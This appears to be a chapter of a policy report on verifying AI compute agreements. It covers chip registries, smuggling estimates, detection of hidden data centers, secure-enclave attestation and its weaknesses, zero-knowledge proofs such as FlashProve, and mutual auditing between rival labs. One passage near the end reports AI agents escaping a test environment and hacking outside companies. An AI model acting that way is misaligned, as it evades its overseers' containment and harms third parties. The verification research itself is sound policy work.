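*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through the supply chain and relying less on searching for secret data centers. Covert sites may be hard to detect, and advances in distributed training increasingly allow several small sites to work as one large one. The supply chain depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors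 at a handful of factories could therefore record every new AI chip before anyone bought it.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to locate it, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers accounts for only 15% of the chips.

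A chip registry would close some of these gaps by listing each chip's owner and location and requiring an update whenever the chip was sold or moved. But the entries would be declarations too, so someone would have to check them. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to detect any chips being removed.

Chips could also report their location. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometers away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the region without revealing the exact building. If someone extracted the key from the chip, however, another device could reply in its place. The method also requires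 new chips or a second processor added to old ones.

Confirming a chip's location doesn't identify who is using it. At the hearing described below, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A registry would need to be combined with rental records to show such remote use.

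### What smuggling reveals about sales records

American export controls have tested how well a seller can track its chips when buyers have a strong reason to deceive it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

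Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A verifier would make a similar comparison, which here reveals a gap of about 50,000 chips but not where they are. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled them. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating, and that Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. A seller who is refused an inspection can do little except stop selling, so a verifier would need a legal right to enter.

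Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. The first starts from the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch raised this to 530,000 after adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, with a median of 25%. The second multiplies the likely number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gives 700,000. Some of the same chips probably appear in the evidence for both estimates, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

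Other evidence suggests large-scale smuggling. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a mismatch in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports. A verifier could routinely make the same comparison, and a smuggler would have to falsify both countries' records to make them agree.

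### Searching for buildings

When records don't reveal undeclared computing, a verifier can look for the data centers. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and must shed the same amount of heat, which usually requires cooling towers or large chillers. These look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square meters. In one analysis cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, an automated classifier of satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

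The cooling equipment of a data center with 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a data center with 100 fits into a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 chips, although they acknowledge that this figure relies on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also cannot rule out that a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would escape detection. Data centers with more than 100,000 chips are hard to hide, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s.

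Electricity records may reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. A house with that load would stand out. So would most businesses running a training cluster, because the cluster would draw power around the clock, while most businesses use far less at night. Among 796 commercial buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a load that steady. Utilities already search for hidden loads of this size. BC Hydro, in British Columbia, compared the power leaving its substations with the power its customers paid for, and cut theft by illegal cannabis growers by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each of those sites drew 20 to 40 kilowatts.

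Grid data alone do not reveal a small cluster at a site that uses much more electricity for other purposes, so inspectors would have to visit. Parshall applies the sampling logic used in recomputation to these visits. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over two years would need about 130 clusters of 16 chips, and the United States has roughly 235,000 sites that could hide one. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within the two years. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 clusters, so the same chance would take about 24,000 inspections a year. That burden is heavy but not absurd, since the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

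Finding one cluster could expose the operator's other clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that inspectors may find evidence on one machine that links it to the others, although the operator can make this difficult. The operator also needs technicians, electricians and landlords, any of whom might reveal the operation.

Hiding chips in larger clusters takes fewer sites, but fewer places could conceal each cluster. The 20,000 chips that Larkfield might keep elsewhere would draw about 32 megawatts. Parshall counts only about fifty industrial sites in the United States large enough to mask that draw, few enough that inspectors could visit them all.

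These estimates assume that an inspector always recognises a hidden cluster and that the meter readings are genuine. Both assumptions are reasonable for a government checking its own territory, but a government would have little reason to trust another state's electricity data. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid.

### How much could stay untracked?

Published figures for the share of the world's AI chips outside anyone's records vary widely, mostly because they measure different things.

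| Chips | Share of world total | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At no publicly catalogued site | 85% | The catalogue covers only large sites visible in public sources |
| With no traceable owner | About 5% | Further work could trace most of the 4.5 million chips still without a named owner |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | About 3% (1% to 7%) | A quarter of smuggling comes to light (10% to 80%) |

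The 85% mostly reflects how little anyone has looked for these chips. Most belong to well-known companies that could say where they are. The 5% is a rough judgement by Koopmanschap and Barten, who expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for. The smuggling estimate is the most carefully derived, but it covers only one country. Smuggled chips may also be counted among those without a traceable owner, so the shares cannot be added together.

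A small share can still be a large amount of computing. If the million unaccounted-for chips were H100s working together, they could perform 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a quarter, thirty times California's threshold. Many owners probably hold them, so the million is better understood as an upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Still, *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the number of untracked chips matters more than the percentage, because an agreement fails once someone has enough of them for one large forbidden run. It adds that states that foresee a ban may stockpile chips before it begins, and may refuse to let anyone track the chips in their military data centers.

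## How much must a developer reveal to be checked?

Today, checking what a chip computed usually requires a person or machine to examine the developer's code, data or weights. The parties therefore have to agree on who or what will examine this material, and on what information may be released afterwards. A developer may one day be able to prove that it followed a rule while revealing almost nothing else.

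### What a developer could lose

Model weights are the most obvious secret, because anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. They are also too large for anyone to memorise. At 4 bits each, the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 200 gigabytes, so a data center can protect them by limiting how much data leaves the building.

Algorithms are harder to protect because they can be short. A better way of filtering data or updating weights might fit into 500 characters, one four-hundred-millionth the size of those weights. An inspector who reads the text may remember it without trying. Training data is too large to memorise, but an inspector could easily remember which sources Larkfield used and in what proportions.

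Customers' messages are private, and Larkfield may have promised not to store them, let alone show them to anyone. If Larkfield does military work, a government could refuse an inspection that the company would accept, because even a sudden rise in chip use might reveal a military project.

The harm also depends on who sees the secret. A rival company could use Larkfield's algorithms the next day. An independent auditor has no use for them, but if it inspects every developer, it holds all their secrets and becomes a target for thieves.

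The methods described so far expose different things. Invoices and chip registries show the verifier how many chips there are and where, which is most sensitive for military sites. A power meter also shows when large jobs run, and regular changes in its readings reveal how long each training step takes. Hashes of network traffic reveal nothing until the verifier issues a challenge, when the developer has to hand over the records behind them. Auditors working from a job log see code, data and some customers' messages. Recomputation exposes the most, because whoever controls the machines used for the rerun could copy the code, data and checkpoints.

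### Inspectors with restricted access

The oldest way to limit exposure is to control what inspectors can carry away. The inspectors could work at Larkfield's offices, on Larkfield's computers, in a room without phones or outside connections. They would leave with only a form whose questions both sides had agreed on in advance.

Suppose the form lists 300 sampled jobs and allows three answers for each: the job matches the log, it does not, or the inspectors could not decide. The form can carry at most about 475 bits (300 × log₂ 3), roughly as much as 60 characters of text. An inspector who used the answers as a code could smuggle out very little information, and would have to report false violations to do it.

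The form cannot stop inspectors from remembering what they read. Larkfield could split the work so that one inspector sees the data and another sees the training code, and a cooling-off period could keep either from going straight to work for a competitor. AI systems could do the reading instead and have their memory wiped afterward, but Larkfield would have to trust whoever wiped it.

Larkfield also needs a way to keep secrets out of the report without hiding bad news. One solution is to let Larkfield remove technical details but not answers, and to let the inspectors state whether their conclusions depend on anything it removed. METR could do this at Anthropic.

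Restricted access needs no new technology, so it could begin immediately. But everyone who receives the form has to trust the people who filled it in. An American regulator could appoint inspectors it trusts to examine Larkfield, but a Chinese official would have little reason to believe them. Rival governments might prefer to let machines do the checking in a sealed room that both sides have inspected.

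### Attestation by secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read what is inside. Attestation allows someone far away to confirm which software the enclave is running. It generally works as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, and uses its own master key to sign a certificate saying that the chip is genuine.
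2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software that it loads.
3. The verifier sends a new random number, and the chip signs the hash and the number together. The number prevents anyone from replaying an old statement.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the hash with that of a program it has approved.

Larkfield and a verifier could agree on a checking program that both had read. Larkfield would load its code and data into the enclave, where the program would examine them and output only "yes" or "no". The verifier would learn that the approved program had run and what answer it gave.

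AI companies are already developing this technology to protect secrets. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes handling encrypted data that only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read. One of the company's two main reasons is to secure its model weights.

Attestation is harder to use for verification, because the developer being checked owns the machine. A company that rents servers mainly worries about hackers and dishonest staff, and guards can keep both away from the hardware. If Larkfield wanted to cheat, its own technicians could open the server and work on it for months. Nvidia's H100 already supports attestation, but the protection does not extend to sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article from the technology company noze.

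Such attacks don't require a large budget. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel server processors. They showed that a stolen key also undermines Nvidia's protected mode for GPUs, which relies on the processor next to them. A developer could use such a key to put a valid signature on a false statement about what software it ran. A manufacturer can cancel a key it knows is stolen, but the developer would hide the theft.

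The chip maker's nationality matters because the master key is as powerful as all the chips' keys together. Whoever controls it can certify a chip that doesn't exist. If a Chinese verifier relied on attestations from Nvidia chips, it would have to believe that the American government had never obtained Nvidia's key or ordered a hidden flaw. American officials would have the same worry about chips from Huawei. China voiced such a suspicion in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. The problem is much smaller for a domestic audit, in which Larkfield, its regulator and the chip maker all answer to the same courts.

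### Guarantee processors

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, proposes a "guarantee processor", a separate device that monitors an AI chip and checks whether its work obeys a rule. Guarantee processors on thousands of chips could, for example, count the operations in a training run and report only whether the total stayed below a limit. The design would be open source, so any party could search it for backdoors instead of having to trust the chip maker.

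A sealed casing, which Petrie and Aarne call a secure enclosure, would protect the processor and the chip. If a verifier only wants to know what the chips did in the past, the casing just has to show signs of tampering, so that nobody could open many devices undetected. To enforce a promise about future use, the device would have to disable the chip permanently before anyone could bypass the rule or extract the keys. Otherwise, a developer might openly break the casing and keep using the chip.

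The rules will change as AI does, so the processor would accept updates, but only if enough of the parties named in advance approved them. Choosing those parties is as much a political problem as a technical one. If two governments both had to sign every update, neither could secretly use an update against the other, but either could block an urgent repair.

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate cost increases of 1% to 2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. Time is a greater obstacle than cost. They wanted the system ready by 2027, before the largest data centers were built, but they estimated that manufacturers would take one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chips, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones. If manufacturers began today, guarantee processors would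 come to cover frontier development sometime between mid-2030 and late 2034.

Retrofitting would be quicker. Engineers could plug a device into a spare slot in the server or replace the network card, through which a chip exchanges data with other machines. This would also work for countries that cannot buy the newest chips. However, a cheat could detach an added device more easily than one built into the chip, so the casing would matter more. Updating the chips' firmware, their built-in control software, would be quicker still, but it would bring back the weaknesses of existing hardware and make outside inspection harder.

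### FlashProve: proof that a model wrote a reply

Zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics to keep information secret. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, gives a simple example. A program adds two private numbers and publishes the total, 5. Anyone can check a proof that the program ran correctly, but nobody can tell from the proof whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Running a language model is a much longer calculation of the same kind, in which the private numbers are the weights.

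Such proofs used to require far too much computing. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still called them infeasible for large models (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*). On 2 November, Anthropic announced FlashProve, a prototype that its researchers built with colleagues from the universities EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare. With FlashProve, a provider commits to a model and then proves that each reply came from it (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026).

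Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. The provider first spends about 39 minutes preparing a commitment to the weights, which covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. For each request, the provider records the steps of the calculation and generates a proof that it used the committed weights and followed the rules. The verifier needs the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof. The proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

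A proof this small can cover billions of steps because the provider encodes its record so that an error in one step spreads through much of the encoded version. Checks at a few random positions will then almost certainly expose the error. Razzaq (2026) notes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that FlashProve builds its proofs from hash functions. In such proofs, a hash of the committed record determines which positions to check, so the provider cannot choose convenient ones.

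The technical report's main test checks fewer tokens than its headline speed suggests. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese account of the report, explains that each request has 1,024 tokens and that each proof confirms only that the committed model gave the highest score to the single token after the prompt. One H100 can prove 24 such requests in about 223 seconds. That is 110 tokens a second counting every token in the requests, but only one checked output token every nine seconds. The researchers also checked every token of the replies, which took no measurable extra time and gave a speed of about 39 checked tokens a second.

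Proving a request takes about 72 times as much GPU time as normal prefill, the stage in which a server reads a whole text at once, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The overhead would be smaller relative to the full work of answering a customer, because writing a reply token by token is slower than reading it.

FlashProve has several other limits:

- It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far less than a long conversation or an agent's working session.
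- It proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently, so an honest server may give a reply that the proved version would not.
- The proof comes after the reply. A customer could act on a forged answer before the check exposes it.
- It hides the weights, the intermediate values and the choice of experts (the parts of the network that handle each token), but not the model's architecture.

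The first limit may not last long. noze reports that the startup Attestable has announced a similar system with a window of 16,000 tokens, although the company labels its results alpha, an early test version.

The software also needs more checking. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that the protocol is sound and reveals nothing extra. But the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and Pogorelec notes that the part that generates proofs has not been formally checked. A bug in the verifier's software could let a false proof pass, and a bug in the developer's software could leak the weights.

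FlashProve would protect Larkfield's weights but not its customers' privacy. A customer who checks a reply already knows the prompt, so the check reveals nothing new, but a regulator checking the same reply would have to read someone else's conversation. In principle, a proof could keep the prompt and reply private too, and show that they match a hash Larkfield had committed to earlier.

Anthropic suggests that regulators could use such proofs to confirm that a company's chips are serving customers, as a pacing rule might require. But 孙 notes that the proofs cannot rule out the company also training another model. Larkfield could also exaggerate how many chip-hours the requests took, as it could with recomputation.

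### Proving only a sample

Proving a computation takes 72 times as much work as the computation itself, so proving all 70 million chip-hours of Larkfield's inference would take about 5 billion chip-hours, 23 times what its chips can do in a quarter. But a verifier only needs proofs for a random sample, provided that Larkfield has committed to all its prompts and replies before the sample is drawn.

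At FlashProve's measured speed, the cost of a sample is tiny:

| Requests proved | H100 chip-hours | Chance of catching 1% false replies | Chance of catching 0.1% | Chance of catching 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.8 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 8 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 77 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

These figures assume short requests and a model like Maverick. If Larkfield's model and conversations made each proof take a thousand times as much computing, 3,000 proofs would still take less than 8,000 chip-hours, about 0.01% of its inference. An overhead of 72 times therefore rules out proving every reply but allows an audit of a sample. Recomputing the same sample would take less computing, but Larkfield would have to put its weights on a machine that the verifier trusted. With FlashProve, the weights would stay under Larkfield's control.

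### Proofs of training

Training is harder to prove because the developer has to account for every change to the weights as well as the model's outputs. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, set out a design in June 2026. Before training starts, the developer publishes one hash:

h = H(H(specification) ∘ root(data) ∘ root(W₀))

The specification is a private description of the model and a complete training step, and W₀ is the set of starting weights. A root is a single hash that represents a whole collection and lets the developer later prove that one item belongs to it without showing the others.

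During training, the chips hash some of their intermediate results at every step, and a device on the network cables hashes the data passing between servers. The developer produces all the other hashes, so without this device it could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place.

The auditor then picks a step and some random values within it. The developer repeats that part of the calculation on its own chips and generates a proof that the values match the earlier hashes and follow the private specification. The proof is about 200 kilobytes, and the auditor can infer little more than the model's approximate size and number of layers.

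The same system could enforce a compute limit. Each proof would include a running total:

total(t) = total(t − 1) + operations in step t, with total(t) ≤ limit

Larkfield could then prove that a run had stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP without revealing its architecture or data. It could similarly prove that a public filter had flagged less than an agreed share of its training data.

Sampling makes the design practical by reducing how much must be proved. A single large matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, produces about 34 million values. Proving them all would require about 5 × 10¹³ constraints, the equations that a proof has to satisfy. Proving 4,605 values chosen at random requires about 7 × 10⁹, over 7,000 times fewer. If at least 1% of the values are wrong, the chance that the sample includes none of the wrong ones is at most about one in 10²⁰.

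The auditor can also sample parts of the run. Based on Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures, proving one layer of one training step would take about 58 chip-hours, and proving a complete step of 126 layers would take about 7,200. They estimate that a training run of this size takes roughly 10 million chip-hours. Checking 300 complete steps would add 22% to that, while checking 300 randomly chosen layers would add only 0.2%. Both checks would be equally likely to find a false item if the share of false layers were the same as the share of false steps.

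The developer would also pay for the preparations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because the chips have to produce exactly repeatable results. That is far less than the 500,000-fold overhead that Baker and colleagues reported for earlier methods, but the largest part of the estimate rests on tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs.

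The design does not yet cover much of modern AI development, including mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centers. Larkfield, for example, could not use it for a run that spanned both its sites. The design also leaves out traffic between chips inside one server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add all of these later without starting again.

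More fundamentally, the central step may not work at all. It requires a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for a complete language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use, even for a model with a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest part of their plan and accept that failure could force them to redesign the protocol. They also expect between 100 and 1,000 accidental hardware errors in a run of this size, and have no reliable way yet to distinguish them from deliberate changes. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept will take about 36 months, until mid-2029, which looks optimistic with thirteen research problems still open.

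Even a finished system would still require trust in hardware. The auditor would have to install the device on the network cables, and the developer would have to trust that it only hashed the traffic. In the meantime, the developer could use network cards that attest to their own software, but the verifier would then depend on another manufacturer's keys.

### The methods compared

The costs below are not directly comparable, because some methods add to the cost of all training and others only to the cost of the sampled work.

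| Method | Secrets exposed, and to whom | Who or what must be trusted | Cost | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted inspectors | Code, data and some messages, to a few people | The inspectors | Staff time | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Timing and size of jobs, to the verifier | Whoever installs and reads the meters | Low per sensor | Tested on single GPUs and in simulations |
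| Recomputation | Weights, code and data, to whoever controls the machines | The operator of those machines | 0.3% to 30% of a training run, depending on how often the developer saves checkpoints | Works for some inference; training tested on small models |
| Attestation by existing chips | A hash of the software, to the verifier | The chip maker, and the owner not to open the machine | Built into some current chips | Available, but vulnerable to physical attack |
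| Guarantee processors | The result of each rule check, to the verifier | The device's makers and the parties that approve updates | Target of 1% to 2% of data center cost | About 4 to 8 years if built into chips; sooner if retrofitted |
| FlashProve | Architecture, prompts and replies, to the verifier | The cryptography and its software | 72 to 94 times normal processing for each request proved | Research prototype, up to 1,024 tokens |
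| Proofs of training | Number of layers and approximate size, to the auditor | The cryptography and the network device | Estimated 2% to 10% of training, plus the sampled proofs | Design only; proof of concept in 2029 at the earliest |

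## Could AI companies check one another?

Rival AI companies could check one another's compute, and they have the skill and some motive to do it well, but none is publicly known to have done so. Competition law is a large part of the difficulty, because the records used to show that each company is keeping to a limit would also prove that competitors agreed on one.

### Inspectors, a shared auditor or an exchange of reports

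Suppose Larkfield and Stonebridge, an invented rival of the same size, each promise to keep capabilities research below 15% of their compute. The simplest way to check is direct inspection, in which each company's engineers work inside the other. They would see job logs, code and data, as an outside auditor would, and each company would pay its own inspectors. If Stonebridge pulled out, each company would send the other's engineers home, and within a day neither could check the other, but the engineers would remember what they had learned. Direct inspection also becomes unwieldy as more companies join. Five companies would need 20 inspections, because each would inspect the other four.

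A shared auditor would need only five. It would see everything, while each company would learn only a short verdict on the others, such as "within the limit". The companies could pay into a common fund a year in advance, in proportion to their compute, so that none could threaten to withhold the auditor's fee. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a "mutual auditor" in 2023 to test models for dangerous capabilities. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that each developer would sign its own contract with the auditor and promise to pause certain work if any developer's model failed. If a company left, the auditor would tell the others, who could decide whether to continue without that company.

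The companies could also exchange reports. Each would encrypt its compute report, deposit it with a neutral agent and send the others a hash of it. The agent would release the reports only when every company had filed, so no company would disclose its figures without getting the others' in return, or change its own after seeing them. Nobody would see any code, and the companies would only have to pay the agent and prepare their own reports. But if one company left, the agent could not release any reports unless the rules let the rest go ahead. A company could also file invented figures to obtain the others' real ones, so each report would need an audit before it was deposited.

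### The 2025 cross-testing exercise

The nearest precedent came in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's models. The exercise showed that direct competitors can examine each other's products and publish what they find. Felstead notes that it was limited to models the companies had already released to the public.

Checking compute would be much harder than testing models. A rival can test a released model remotely and repeat any test that gives an odd result. Past computing can be checked only through records, and the company being checked keeps most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic also knew which models they were testing, whereas a compute check has to establish that the company has declared all its workloads. Job logs would also show a competitor what the company is working on now, while testing a public model reveals few secrets.

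### Why rivals might be good at it

If Larkfield exaggerated how many chip-hours a training run had needed, engineers at its rival Stonebridge would be more likely than an accountant to notice, because they run the same kinds of jobs on the same kinds of chips. The AI Futures Project lists representatives of other companies among the possible auditors for this kind of rule.

AI companies would also have a reason to check one another carefully. An auditor may prefer not to find problems at a company that pays it, but if Stonebridge is holding back its own research, every hour of computing that Larkfield hides puts Stonebridge further behind.

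Verification could also let AI companies promise to slow down if their rivals do. In an essay on AI systems that design their own successors, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or briefly halt its work if its closest rivals did too and it could verify that they had. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) contrasts this with a 2023 open letter that asked every laboratory to stop large training runs for six months. The letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused, since none could be confident that the others would.

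OpenAI's charter contains an older promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The charter does not define such a project or provide for anyone to check whether one exists, so OpenAI alone would decide whether a project qualified.

### A worked example

The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each does better by cheating. The numbers below are invented and measure how good each outcome is for a company, counting both its profits and its share of the danger.

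| | Stonebridge slows | Stonebridge races |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield slows** | 8 each | Larkfield 1, Stonebridge 10 |
| **Larkfield races** | Larkfield 10, Stonebridge 1 | 4 each |

Without verification, Larkfield does better by racing, whatever Stonebridge does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if Stonebridge slows, and 4 instead of 1 if Stonebridge races. Stonebridge reasons the same way, so both race and get 4, although each would get 8 if both slowed.

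Now suppose that each company promises to slow only while the other does, and that a check catches secret racing with probability p. When Stonebridge catches Larkfield, it goes back to racing and both get 4. Larkfield's expected payoff from cheating is then

4p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 6p

Honesty yields 8, so cheating is worse whenever p is greater than one third. If the check catches cheating half the time, cheating yields only 7. The scheme described earlier, which caught cheating three times in ten because hidden data centers were hard to find, would narrowly fail, since cheating would yield 8.2. No fine is needed in this example because the threat that the other company will start racing again is enough to deter cheating.

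The required detection rate depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 30 instead of 10, the check would have to succeed about 85% of the time. A slower check would also have to succeed more often. If Larkfield had already gained a lead worth keeping by the time Stonebridge caught it, and so ended up with 7 instead of 4, the check in the original example would have to succeed two-thirds of the time. Verification also does not make either company hold back first, so if each expects the other to race, both will still race.

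Companies could reduce that last problem by starting small. Larkfield and Stonebridge might each cut capabilities research by five percentage points, check the result for a quarter, and then cut further. The AI Futures Project thinks repeated rounds could allow gradual de-escalation once every company trusts the assessments. It also calls the arrangement very fragile, because any leading company could defect and send the others back to racing.

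### What the letter and the essay ask for

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. It does not ask companies to make such a deal. The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. According to Axios, the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

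OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Endorsing it required little of them, since it does not commit any company to slow down or open its records. IFP, which puts the number of signers at more than 1,300, notes that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims and is broad enough to fit many policies. IFP would respond to the letter's request by forming a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, hardware testbeds and eventually a fully verifiable data center. Companies would develop the tools together without yet agreeing on any limit.

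Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) asks for more, in three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants governments to require the first step of every leading company, and says parts of the second are "legally challenging" and need government support.

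The first step resembles the shared auditor, especially if the same evaluators work at several companies. But Anthropic promises to admit evaluators regardless of what rivals do. The second step does depend on rivals, and the law is least favorable there.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. It proposed laws to require such evaluators and to set "speed limits" that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier statement that it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did. A rival deciding whether to rely on that statement would want to know which position is the company's policy.

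### Secrets, weak checks and outsiders

Direct inspection exposes a company's most valuable secrets to its rivals' staff, who are best able to use them. Larkfield could require Stonebridge's inspectors to stay out of research for a year afterwards, but it would depend on Stonebridge to enforce this. A shared auditor avoids most of this problem but lacks much of the rivals' expertise. Former employees of several companies could supply some of that expertise.

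Companies also have less reason to look for cheating that benefits them both than for cheating that helps one at the other's expense. If Larkfield and Stonebridge both count profitable product research as safety work, neither gains by objecting, and each knows the other could expose it in return. A scandal might also bring stricter regulation for both. They could quietly choose a lenient auditor for the same reasons.

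Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that the company calling for a slowdown was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf adds in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that those supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. In the worked example, the threat of renewed racing replaces such penalties. That threat protects Stonebridge if Larkfield cheats, but it doesn't protect the public if both companies do.

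Companies that don't join can make the deal pointless. If an outsider overtook Larkfield and Stonebridge while they slowed down, slowing together might be worth only 3 to each, and they would do better to race even with perfect verification. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up if American ones halted. A deal among American companies could therefore gain some time, but they would need a way to end it if the gap closed.

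### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. Some kinds are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering any justification. These usually include agreements to fix prices or limit output.

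Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. The 15% cap is a less obvious case because it could increase the supply of existing models, but Larkfield and Stonebridge would still be agreeing to develop new models more slowly.

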